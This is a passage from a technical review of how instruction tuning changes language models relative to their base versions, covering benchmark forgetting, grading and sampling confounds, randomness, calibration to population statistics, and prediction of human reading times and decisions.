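| Language | 8.7, 7.7 | 9.2, 8.3 | 9.5, 7.2 | 8.6, 8.3 |
| Liberal arts | 8.7, 7.2 | 6.6, 5.7 | 5.3, 5.6 | 5.3, 4.6 |
| Mathematics | 7.7, 18.9 | 4.2, 19.0 | 6.2, 17.8 | 4.5, 15.9 |
| Science and technology | 6.5, 11.4 | 5.4, 11.9 | 4.5, 10.4 | 4.4, 9.5 |
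| Total | 8.5, 10.5 | 8.2, 11.0 | 8.0, 8.9 | 6.7, 8.2 |

Gains exceeded losses at every model size, so the average score rose slightly. But the 3-billion-parameter assistant got 8.5% of the questions wrong that its base model had got right, and the figure for the 32-billion-parameter assistant was 6.7%. Forgetting decreased with model size in common sense, logic, liberal arts and science, but not in culture or language.

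The largest losses were in the groups called culture and knowledge, but these names are misleading. The culture group has only two tasks, both from BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. In one, the model judges whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and in the other it recommends a film. The knowledge group combines general-knowledge questions from MMLU, questions about short stories from MCTest, and a task that involves counting objects in a list, so a loss there could come from worse counting or reading.

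Harmon and colleagues also grouped benchmarks that showed similar patterns of forgetting. This makes some groups look worse than others even if the differences are partly due to chance. Part of the 23.4% loss in the knowledge group at 14 billion parameters comes from an unusually good base model. After the correction for guessing, that model scored 76.9% on this group, compared with only 69.4% for the 32-billion-parameter base model.

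Still, the loss in culture appeared at all four sizes, and it was larger in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, at 25.3% forgotten and 3.9% gained. This is too consistent to be random, but it may not be lost knowledge, because only the base models were given solved examples before each question. Examples would clarify the conventions that partly determine which sentences about sport count as plausible, or which film counts as similar to four others. Giving the assistants the same examples would show how much of the loss remains.

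The gains in mathematics have a similar weakness. Seven of the nine mathematics tests come from MMLU, where the base models had to answer without reasoning first, while the assistants could reason at length. Much of the increase of 16 to 19 points may therefore come from the extra reasoning. Harmon and colleagues attribute the gains after instruction tuning mostly to assistants making better use of what the base model already knew.

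The language group includes HellaSwag, on which OpenAI's SFT and PPO versions of GPT-3 had lost points. In this group, losses exceeded gains by 0.3 to 2.3 points at every model size. Harmon and colleagues also cite a 2024 report in which DeepSeek found that instruction tuning lowered sentence-completion scores even at 67 billion parameters. Text completion seems to be one of the few skills that assistant training regularly makes slightly worse, though a 0.3-point difference in one group of tests is weak evidence by itself.

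### Specialised models that answer in the wrong form

Some of the highest forgetting scores are for models that their developers trained further for mathematics or programming. Each row compares one of these models with an earlier model, and the scores are again corrected for guessing.

| Model | Trained for | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2, 8B | mathematics | 28.8 | 4.2 |
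| Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, 7B | mathematics | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning, 7B | programming | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| OpenThinker3, 7B | reasoning on a mix of subjects | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| QwQ, 32B | reasoning | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| LIMO, 32B | reasoning, with little data | 2.6 | 6.2 |

Harmon and colleagues read individual replies to find out why. The models had to end their replies with the word "Answer" and a letter. When the options were numbers, one family of programming models gave the number instead of the letter. The Nemotron models often placed their answer inside Python code. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct followed the instructions poorly and sometimes wrote random text in several languages. A marking program that looks for a letter on the last line can't credit these replies, even when the answer is right.

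The researchers also directly tested how much the prompt matters, using Qwen2.5-Coder, a version of the Qwen2.5 base model that Alibaba pretrained further on code. When given a bare question in chat format, the model seemed to have forgotten a great deal, often because it answered and then went on to write code. The losses were much smaller when the prompt included solved examples. The researchers warn that their measure can count knowledge as forgotten when the model still has it but the test fails to bring it out.

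The range of subjects in the training data seems to matter too. OpenThinker3, which was trained on a broad mix of subjects, lost less than half as much as the Nemotron model of the same size. But these models differ in many other ways, and Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the results of training an assistant further on large amounts of data.

They conclude that current post-training causes much less forgetting than earlier research on teaching neural networks one task after another would suggest. The results support this for the general-purpose models. For the specialised ones, much of the measured loss could disappear if the marking program recognised more kinds of answer.

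Averaging a model's parameters before and after training gave Lin and colleagues their best compromise between reward and benchmark scores, but it was unreliable here. Harmon and colleagues tried

merged parameters = α × (parameters before) + (1 − α) × (parameters after)

on three models, with different values of α. OpenThinker-7B improved slightly. Adding even a small share of the earlier parameters made Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenThinker3 worse, and the merged OpenThinker3 often repeated words without reaching an answer. Harmon and colleagues suggest that training may have moved the parameters too far from their starting point for an average to work. Averaging may therefore suit a short round of RLHF better than long training on reasoning.

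### Twenty attempts at each problem

The results look much worse for assistants in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026). The study covered eight base models and the eight assistants made from them, with between 600 million and 1 trillion parameters. Each model had 20 attempts at every problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right, a measure known as pass@20. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school-level word problems, when the prompt contained no solved examples and when it contained eight.

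| Model | Base, no examples | Assistant, no examples | Base, 8 examples | Assistant, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 86.5 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| SmolLM, 3B | 86.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 90.1 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 56.7 | 61.9 | 73.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 97.7 | 67.9 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 | 69.9 | 97.1 | 95.8 |
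| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

Without examples in the prompt, the Llama 3 70B assistant scored 32.7 points lower than its base model, and Kimi-K2, the largest model tested, scored 31.2 points lower than its own. With eight examples, the gaps shrank to 3.9 and 2.1 points. Munjal and colleagues conclude that assistants depend on particular prompting patterns, and that instruction tuning may change which prompts bring out a model's reasoning.

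Forgotten arithmetic can't explain the large gaps. Adding eight examples to the prompt raised the Llama 3 70B assistant's score by 33 points without changing its parameters. The Qwen3 assistant with 14 billion parameters is also unlikely to be worse at school problems than the one with 0.6 billion, yet it scored 18 points lower without examples. In the same study, Kimi-K2's assistant solved 94.2% of Math-500, a set of much harder problems.

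The required format is a more likely cause. Munjal and colleagues told the assistants to reply in JSON, a structured data format, with their reasoning in one field and a short answer in another. Software repaired some malformed replies. The base models could write freely, and a small language model then picked out the first final answer. Solved examples may have helped the assistants mainly by showing them what to put in the answer field. Counting the replies without a usable answer would test this.

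Munjal and colleagues also gave the base models more varied attempts than the assistants. For the base models they used CoT decoding, which starts each of the 20 attempts with a different one of the 20 most probable first tokens, then always continues with the most probable token. The assistants' attempts varied only through random sampling at a temperature of 0.05, which leaves almost no randomness. That temperature raises each token's probability to the power of 20 before rescaling, so a token with a probability of 60% becomes about 3,300 times as likely as one with 40%. Most of an assistant's 20 attempts would therefore be nearly the same.

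Variety makes a large difference to pass@20. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it solves the problem at least once in 20 attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)²⁰

If each attempt has a 20% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts is correct is 98.8%. A model that repeats the same attempt 20 times gains nothing, and if its usual answer is wrong, it scores 0 on that problem. CoT decoding doesn't produce fully independent attempts, but the base model still gets close to 20 chances in this comparison, while the assistant gets little more than one.

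Munjal and colleagues acknowledge that they used different sampling methods for base models and assistants, and they left a comparison using the same method to later work. They wanted to know whether a base model with a stronger search method could match an assistant. They answered that question, but their figures don't measure what the assistants lost in training.

Unequal sampling could also explain why two assistants scored below their base models on MedCalc, a test of about 1,000 clinical calculations, even when given a solved example. Without examples, the Kimi-K2 assistant scored 70.1% and its base model 76.2%. With one example, the gap widened from 6.1 to 14.6 points for Kimi-K2 and from 6.8 to 19.1 for Llama 3 70B. If the format had been the assistants' only problem, an example should have narrowed the gap.

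The results by type of calculation suggest that guessing helped the base models. The smallest Qwen3 base model scored 30% on calculations from laboratory values but 93% on diagnostic scores. Many clinical scores are small whole numbers that doctors get by counting a patient's symptoms or risk factors. A model that guesses at random among ten possible scores has an 88% chance of being right at least once in 20 attempts. Kimi-K2's results also fit this explanation. Without examples, its base model led by 28 points on diagnostic scores, but its assistant led by 11 points on laboratory values, where a lucky guess is less likely.

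The MedCalc tables may also contain errors. The base versions of SmolLM 3B and Llama 3 3B have identical scores in six of the seven categories. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model given no examples has the same scores, to two decimal places, as the 0.6-billion-parameter one given one example. Someone probably copied at least one row by mistake.

### One set of answers, two marking programs

The choice of marking program can change which model appears to be better. Munjal and colleagues marked the Math-500 answers with a standard rule-based program and then with another called Math-Verify. Each cell gives the base model's score first and the assistant's second.

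| Model | Standard program | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3B | 29.0, 67.2 | 33.6, 64.2 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 85.8, 73.4 | 83.0, 83.0 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 88.8, 78.0 | 85.2, 84.4 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 52.6, 59.8 | 53.2, 56.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89.8, 95.2 | 86.0, 89.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 93.8, 94.2 | 89.0, 88.6 |

When graded by the standard program, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 assistant scored 10.8 points lower than its base model. Grading with Math-Verify reduced that loss to 0.8 points, or four of the 500 problems, and eliminated the 8-billion-parameter model's loss of 12.4 points. Switching to Math-Verify changed the assistants' scores more than the base models', so the standard program must have rejected many correct answers because of how the Qwen assistants wrote them.

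Neither program is fully reliable. Munjal and colleagues checked some answers by hand and found that Math-Verify rejected the correct answer 1/4 because the model had used a different typesetting command for the fraction. Both programs rejected a correct "C" because the reference had the letter in brackets inside a text command. Checking by hand only the answers on which the programs disagree could settle most of the uncertainty with little work.

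The smallest Llama model's score roughly doubled under both programs, even though the assistant's 20 attempts were less varied. Assistant training clearly helped this model produce correct solutions to Math-500 problems, but the study doesn't show whether the model learned a new skill or made better use of one it already had.

Munjal and colleagues also tested the assistants on Math-Perturb Hard, a set of 279 problems altered so that memorised solution methods should fail. When graded by the standard program, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 assistant scored 78.0% on Math-500 and 39.8% on the altered problems, a drop of 38.2 points. When graded by Math-Verify, it dropped 16.3 points, from 84.4% to 68.1%. Munjal and colleagues take the drops as a sign that assistants rely on familiar patterns. But they don't report the base models' scores on the altered problems, so it is unclear whether assistant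 training caused this weakness or the problems are simply harder.

### Population statistics

In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested whether models know population statistics, such as the share of 16-year-olds in the United States who have used marijuana. They drew the true figures from ten large datasets, including the census and national health surveys. For five open-weight models between 7 and 70 billion parameters, they compared the assistant with its base model on 94 yes-or-no topics, each broken down by two to five characteristics such as age, sex and income.

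This could expose a kind of loss that ordinary exams miss. If 70% of a group own their homes, a model should give "yes" a probability of 70%, and assistant training can push such probabilities towards 0 or 100%. Plečko and colleagues score a model by

100 × (1 − D / D₀), or 0 if that is negative

where D is the gap between the model's probabilities and the true shares, averaged over the groups of people. D₀ is the same gap for whichever does better of two crude rules, giving every answer 50% or always giving the more common answer 100%. In the home-ownership example, a model that gives "yes" 60% is off by 10 points, half as much as the 50% rule, and scores 50. If training moves its estimate to 90%, it is off by 20 points and scores 0, although it still picks the more common answer.

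Plečko and colleagues found that instruction tuning did not substantially change performance, which fell in some cases and rose in others. This is weak evidence against a general loss, because neither the base models nor the assistants did well. When the models answered yes or no, the best assistant averaged only 17 points out of 100 on these topics. On a selection of 63 topics, a rule that simply gave every group the topic's overall share would have scored 46. A model that already scores near 0 cannot fall much further, because 0 is the minimum score.

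### The first token and the written answer

For the yes-or-no answers, Plečko and colleagues used likelihood scoring, with the options labelled A and B. In their example, A (yes) has a probability of 0.01 and B (no) has 0.03, so they count the model's estimate for "yes" as 0.01 / 0.04, or 25%. The other 96% of the probability is on tokens that aren't answers. An assistant that tends to open with a phrase may put even less probability on the letters, and those probabilities can have little to do with the answer it would write.

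The letter A adds another complication because it is also an English word. Suppose an assistant would begin its reply with the letter of the right option 0.4% of the time and the letter of the wrong option 0.1% of the time, a real preference of 80 to 20. Suppose it would also begin with the word "A" 0.5% of the time, as in "A person of that age", and that the word and the letter are the same token.

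| Position of the right option | Probability of A | Probability of B | Share for the right option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9% | 0.1% | 90% |
| B | 0.6% | 0.4% | 40% |

When the right option is B, the tester would conclude that the assistant had chosen wrongly. Plečko and colleagues reduce this error by presenting the options in every order and averaging the results. But the average here is 65% rather than 80%, so it still understates the assistant's confidence. A base model with the same knowledge that didn't tend to open with a sentence would get 80%.

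The error can also hide a loss. If post-training has sharpened an assistant's probabilities, the flattening effect of the word "A" could bring them closer to the true shares. The mixed results for population statistics therefore do not rule out a loss in some models.

Plečko and colleagues' second method has the model pick a range, such as 0–5%, from 22 options, which avoids treating letter probabilities as population shares. The best assistant did better this way, averaging 33 points. But the method still takes the most probable letter as the answer, so a common opening word can distort the result.

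Testers can start the assistant's reply themselves, for example with "The answer is", and compare the probabilities of the answer letters that could come next, so that they don't have to rely on a program to find the answer in a written reply. They can also report the letters' total probability. If that total is 98% in the base model and 4% in the assistant, a difference between their scores is weak evidence about either model's knowledge.

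## Text prediction, learning from examples and random choice

Most benchmarks have one right answer to each question, but some reward a model for reproducing a spread of answers. These include tests of matching population statistics, predicting the next word of a text, choosing at random, and anticipating what different people will do. Assistants lose points more regularly on next-word prediction, random choice and matching a distribution than on exams or reading comprehension. One might expect this, because base models learn from text that continues similar passages in many different ways. Results for reading times and for learning from examples vary with the model and the measure.

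Suppose a user asks a model to toss a fair coin, and it replies "heads" 90% of the time. No single reply is wrong, but over 100 tosses the model gives about 90 heads, while a real coin gives between 40 and 60 in 96% of such runs. Putting most of the probability on one answer helps on a factual question when that answer is right. If training raises the probability of the right answer from 60% to 90%, the model is wrong 10% of the time instead of 40%.

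Researchers commonly attribute the losses to training towards one preferred answer, which concentrates probability on that answer in these tasks as it does in exam questions. A reward model scores replies one at a time, so a model that always outputs "heads" gets the same reward as one that varies its reply, and a higher reward if raters slightly prefer "heads".

### Next words and reading times

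Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) report in *Predicting vs. Acting* that RLHF models are worse than base models at predicting the next token of arbitrary documents. They suggest that RLHF concentrates probability on phrases that recur across many replies to the same prompt. These phrases keep a long reply coherent, but concentrating probability on them makes it harder for the model to predict a document that doesn't contain them.

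Psychologists use next-word probabilities to model reading. A word's surprisal is −log₂ p, where p is the probability a model gives it, so a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. People tend to read surprising words more slowly. In *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023) tested 26 models on two collections of reading times. The times in the Dundee Corpus come from readers' eye movements, and those in Natural Stories come from people moving through a text word by word at their own pace.

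For each model, the researchers predicted reading times from simple facts such as word length and frequency, then added surprisal and measured how much the prediction improved. They also tried entropy, the model's average surprisal over all possible next words. The table shows the Dundee results for five base models and their assistants. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the average surprisal, so a lower value means better text prediction. For the other two measures, higher is better.

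| Model | Perplexity, base → assistant | Fit using surprisal | Fit using entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 76.4 → 153.5 | 10.33 → 8.97 | 8.58 → 5.57 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 75.3 → 123.4 | 9.44 → 9.13 | 8.04 → 5.30 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 78.3 → 112.1 | 8.21 → 8.67 | 5.14 → 4.53 |
| Falcon, 7B | 97.9 → 131.5 | 9.08 → 11.18 | 7.75 → 8.57 |
| Falcon, 40B | 77.7 → 92.5 | 8.53 → 9.06 | 6.93 → 6.76 |

All five assistants predicted the text worse than their base models on both collections, with perplexity rising by 14% to 101%. But the fit to reading times improved in eight of the ten comparisons that used surprisal. It improved in 15 of 30 comparisons across surprisal, entropy and Rényi entropy, a variant of entropy that gives more weight to unlikely words.

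Kuribayashi and colleagues conclude that tuning often makes models worse at simulating readers. Their stronger evidence comes from comparing assistants with base models. Among base models, those that predict text *less* well fit reading times better. Assistants also predict text less well, so by this trend they should fit reading times better than they do. Of 34 results for assistants, 32 fall below the trend. This suggests that tuning doesn't simply make a large model behave like a small one, but a model can fall below the trend without scoring lower than it did before tuning.

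Prompting can close part of the gap between assistants and base models. The researchers told the assistants that the goal was to reproduce human reading times and that people often make noisy predictions. Averaged over the three Llama 2 assistants, the fit using Rényi entropy rose from 11.56 to 13.11 on Dundee and from 7.73 to 9.43 on Natural Stories. The base models averaged 12.56 and 8.66 without a prompt. But the same prompt lowered the fit using surprisal, and the smallest base models still did best overall. Asking assistants to rank words by difficulty gave correlations near zero.

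Later studies are also mixed. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023) reports that, for half the models tested, instruction tuning either worsened the fit to reading times or left it unchanged. In *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026), tuning weakened the link between surprisal and people's ratings of how novel a metaphor is, except in Llama models on some of the datasets. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) compared 41 models with people's answers about what a character believes. Instruction tuning had no significant effect there, and the model that matched people best was an assistant.

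The final probabilities of large models fit human reading times poorly. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) found that probabilities computed from these models' earlier layers fit as well as those of small models, or better. A poor fit at the output therefore doesn't prove that a model has lost the relevant information.

### Labels with their meanings swapped

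Solved examples in a prompt often cue a task the model already learned in training. To test whether models also learn from the examples themselves, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, swapped the labels, so that positive film reviews were labelled "negative" and vice versa. They put 16 examples of each class in the prompt and scored the model's answers against the original labels. A model with 80% accuracy on normal examples would stay at 80% if it ignored the swapped labels and fall to 20% if it reversed all its answers to follow them.

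The researchers tested Google's PaLM base models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and their instruction-tuned versions, Flan-PaLM. When all the labels were swapped, PaLM's average accuracy over six two-way classification tasks fell as low as 31%, while no Flan-PaLM model scored below random guessing. Instruction tuning had made the models more likely to stick to what the labels normally mean.

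The Flan-PaLM models had not become worse at learning from examples in general. When Jerry Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no relevant meaning to override, the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM scored 9.6 points higher than its base model. Some assistants also follow swapped labels. The score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which had supervised fine-tuning, fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with swapped ones, so it followed the swapped labels more closely than any PaLM model did. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) reports that the larger Llama 2 models follow swapped labels too, with a similar or stronger effect in the base versions than in the assistants.

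A different training mix can partly reverse the loss. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes tuning on examples whose labels are arbitrary symbols, so the model has to work out their meaning from the prompt. When the swapped label was counted as correct, instruction-tuned models scored well below random guessing, and symbol tuning raised them to chance or slightly above. PaLM's 31% would be 69% by that measure, so the recovery seems incomplete, if the two tests are comparable.

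It is also debatable whether an assistant should follow reversed labels. A user who marks "I loved it" as negative has probably made a mistake. The base model treats the examples as a pattern to continue, but an assistant that keeps the labels' normal meanings may be more useful.

### Random numbers, games and poems

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models with four assistants made from each. Three came from stages of the Tülu 3 recipe, and Meta made the fourth. They asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. All the assistants favoured 7, and Meta's gave it most of the time. The base models also chose 7 most often, but only by a small margin. By a standard measure, the assistants' answers were roughly ten or more times further from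 an even spread than the base models' answers.

The pattern holds in other model families. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compares 15 base models with their assistants and finds that every assistant chooses numbers less evenly than its base model. If tuning were equally likely to help or hurt, and the pairs were independent, all 15 assistants would do worse about once in 33,000 cases.

Raising the temperature doesn't fully fix this. If 7 is 1,000 times as likely as 3, a temperature of 3 still leaves it 10 times as likely, and words that aren't numbers become more likely too. West and Potts raised the 8-billion-parameter assistants' temperatures until their next-token probabilities were at least as spread out as the base model's, but the assistants' valid answers were still less evenly distributed than the base model's.

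Asking for ten numbers at once works better by one measure, how evenly the numbers are used. At 70 billion parameters, three of the four assistants then used the numbers more evenly than the base model did, but they did so by avoiding repeats. Ten random draws from eleven numbers typically contain three repeats, as the base model's did, and contain none only about once in 650 tries. The assistants' lists most often contained no repeats.

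Predictable models do worse in games where the opponent can anticipate their moves. West and Potts had each model play 500 ten-round games of rock paper scissors against a program that had access to the model's probabilities and countered its most likely move. In hide and seek, the model hid in one of seven places and the program searched the place the model was most likely to choose. The table shows wins minus losses, in percentage points.

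| Model | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu, instruction tuning only | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, with DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta's assistant | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

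The base model did best every time. Instruction tuning lowered its score, and DPO lowered it considerably further, which fits the idea that preference training concentrates probability on fewer outputs. An assistant that can run code could call a random number generator instead, so these losses matter mainly when the model has to make the random choice within the text it writes.

West and Potts had people compare four-line poems by the 70-billion-parameter base model and two assistants trained from it. They ran a contest on each of four topics, with five poems per model. The base model wrote the most original poem every time. If the three models were equally original, this would happen by chance once in 81 tries. The base model never wrote the most pleasant poem, and it wrote the most preferred one only once. Preference correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but not with originality (−0.08),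 so training on such preferences would do little to reward originality. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar explanation, "typicality bias", in which raters systematically favour familiar text.

That guide also describes a remedy called verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for several answers with their probabilities and then draws one at random. The benefit may come from asking for several answers rather than from the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested prompts that requested up to 100 answers to simple questions. GPT-4o's answers covered 92.8% of the possibilities when the prompt just asked for all the answers, and 87.2% when it also asked for probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. An assistant can evidently list many answers that it would rarely give if asked for one at a time.

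The wording of a request can affect how evenly a model chooses between options. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several models asked to toss a coin split their answers almost evenly between heads and tails in one language but almost always gave the same answer in another.

### Matching a spread of answers

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) collected more than 90 tasks in which the answer varies, such as predicting one person's survey answers from their earlier ones. They tested base models and assistants from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and used whichever of three prompt formats suited each assistant best. Assistants were significantly less accurate than their base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. On eight ordinary tests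 of ability, given in the same way, the assistants were better in 8 of 24 comparisons and worse in 2. The loss was therefore specific to tasks where a model has to adjust to new information about a person or a process.

The researchers also compared each model's probabilities with a known spread of answers, without examples in the prompt. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ D_KL(P ‖ M) + ½ D_KL(Q ‖ M)

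where P is the true distribution, Q the model's, and M the average of the two. It is 0 for a perfect match. The 90% coin scores 0.10 with natural logarithms, or 0.15 with base 2. Each cell below gives the base model, then the assistant, then a version with the researchers' own training.

| Test | Gemma 3, 12B | Qwen3, 14B | Llama 3.1, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| International opinion surveys | 0.094, 0.270, 0.077 | 0.088, 0.274, 0.090 | 0.108, 0.163, 0.091 |
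| Preferences among books | 0.063, 0.328, 0.051 | 0.088, 0.344, 0.070 | 0.061, 0.247, 0.046 |
| Random draws from an urn | 0.071, 0.185, 0.021 | 0.059, 0.198, 0.051 | 0.124, 0.086, 0.032 |

In the table from Sorensen and colleagues, the base model did better than the assistant in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was the Llama assistant's draws from an urn, though the text says assistants did worse on every task. The scores exclude any probability on invalid answers, however, and the base models put only about half of their probability on valid ones, so a user who sampled from a base model would have to discard about half of the answers.

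Their remedy, Spectrum Tuning, trains a model on texts that each describe a task and then list many answers to it in random order. The model learns to predict only the answers. If the text describes a fair coin and then lists an unpredictable mixture of heads and tails, the model's loss is lowest when it gives each a 50% probability. After one pass through the data, the tuned models matched unfamiliar distributions better than their base models in 10 of 21 comparisons and worse in one. They put over 90% of their probability on valid answers.

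Sorensen and colleagues also applied their extra training to the finished assistants. The average divergence fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same as when they started from the base models, so ordinary assistant training hadn't done permanent damage. The result doesn't show whether the extra training recovered an old ability or taught it again.

The best choice of model can also depend on the prompt. On 22 tasks with many valid answers, the researchers took 100 replies from each model and counted the different valid ones. With only a task description, assistants averaged 11.7, base models 5.8 and the new models 36.7. With three examples added, the averages were 20.7, 44.2 and 49.2. But the new models generally did worse than ordinary assistants on standard benchmarks and often ignored requirements such as "in five words".

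### Predicting people's choices

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) reports the largest comparison of this kind, which used 120 pairs of base and assistant models to predict 10,050 decisions by people in games with several rounds. The players divided money, haggled over a price, decided whether to trust a seller, or played repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers gave each model the rules and the history so far, then compared the probabilities it assigned to words such as "accept" and "reject". To keep an assistant's usual opening phrases from distorting the comparison, they wrote the start of each model's reply and excluded a pair if either model put less than 80% of its probability on those words.

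Base models' predictions correlated better with people's decisions in 213 of the 235 remaining comparisons. They still did better about five times as often as the assistants when both had the same prompt, whether in plain text or in the assistant's chat format. Their advantage also grew with model size. In the bargaining game, the typical gap in correlation was 0.22 for models below 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those of at least 14 billion. In the FLAN and Anthropic experiments, by contrast, small models lost the most on ordinary benchmarks, so limited capacity is unlikely to explain the gap here.

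Assistants did better on simpler decisions. They won 57 of 71 comparisons on games played once and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. They also led in the first round of the bargaining, haggling and trust games, but lost heavily from the second round on, by 82 to 4 in bargaining. General forgetting would not produce this pattern. Shapira and colleagues argue that raters reward fair and sensible behaviour, which matches how people act in a single decision quite well but misses how they bluff or retaliate once they have a history with an opponent.

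They attribute the losses to the same concentration of probability, but that may be only part of the explanation. A model that only became more confident would still rank the situations in the same order by how likely people are to accept an offer. A gap of 0.36 in correlation suggests that many assistants also ranked them differently.

*SimBench* (2025), which covers 45 models and 20 datasets across a wider range of human behaviour, reports a similar trade-off between assistant training and simulating diverse opinions. On Plečko and colleagues' population statistics, however, the assistant in every model family scored at least as well overall as its base model. But all the scores were low, and some assistants improved on base models that had scored zero, so better use of the answer format could explain part of the improvement.
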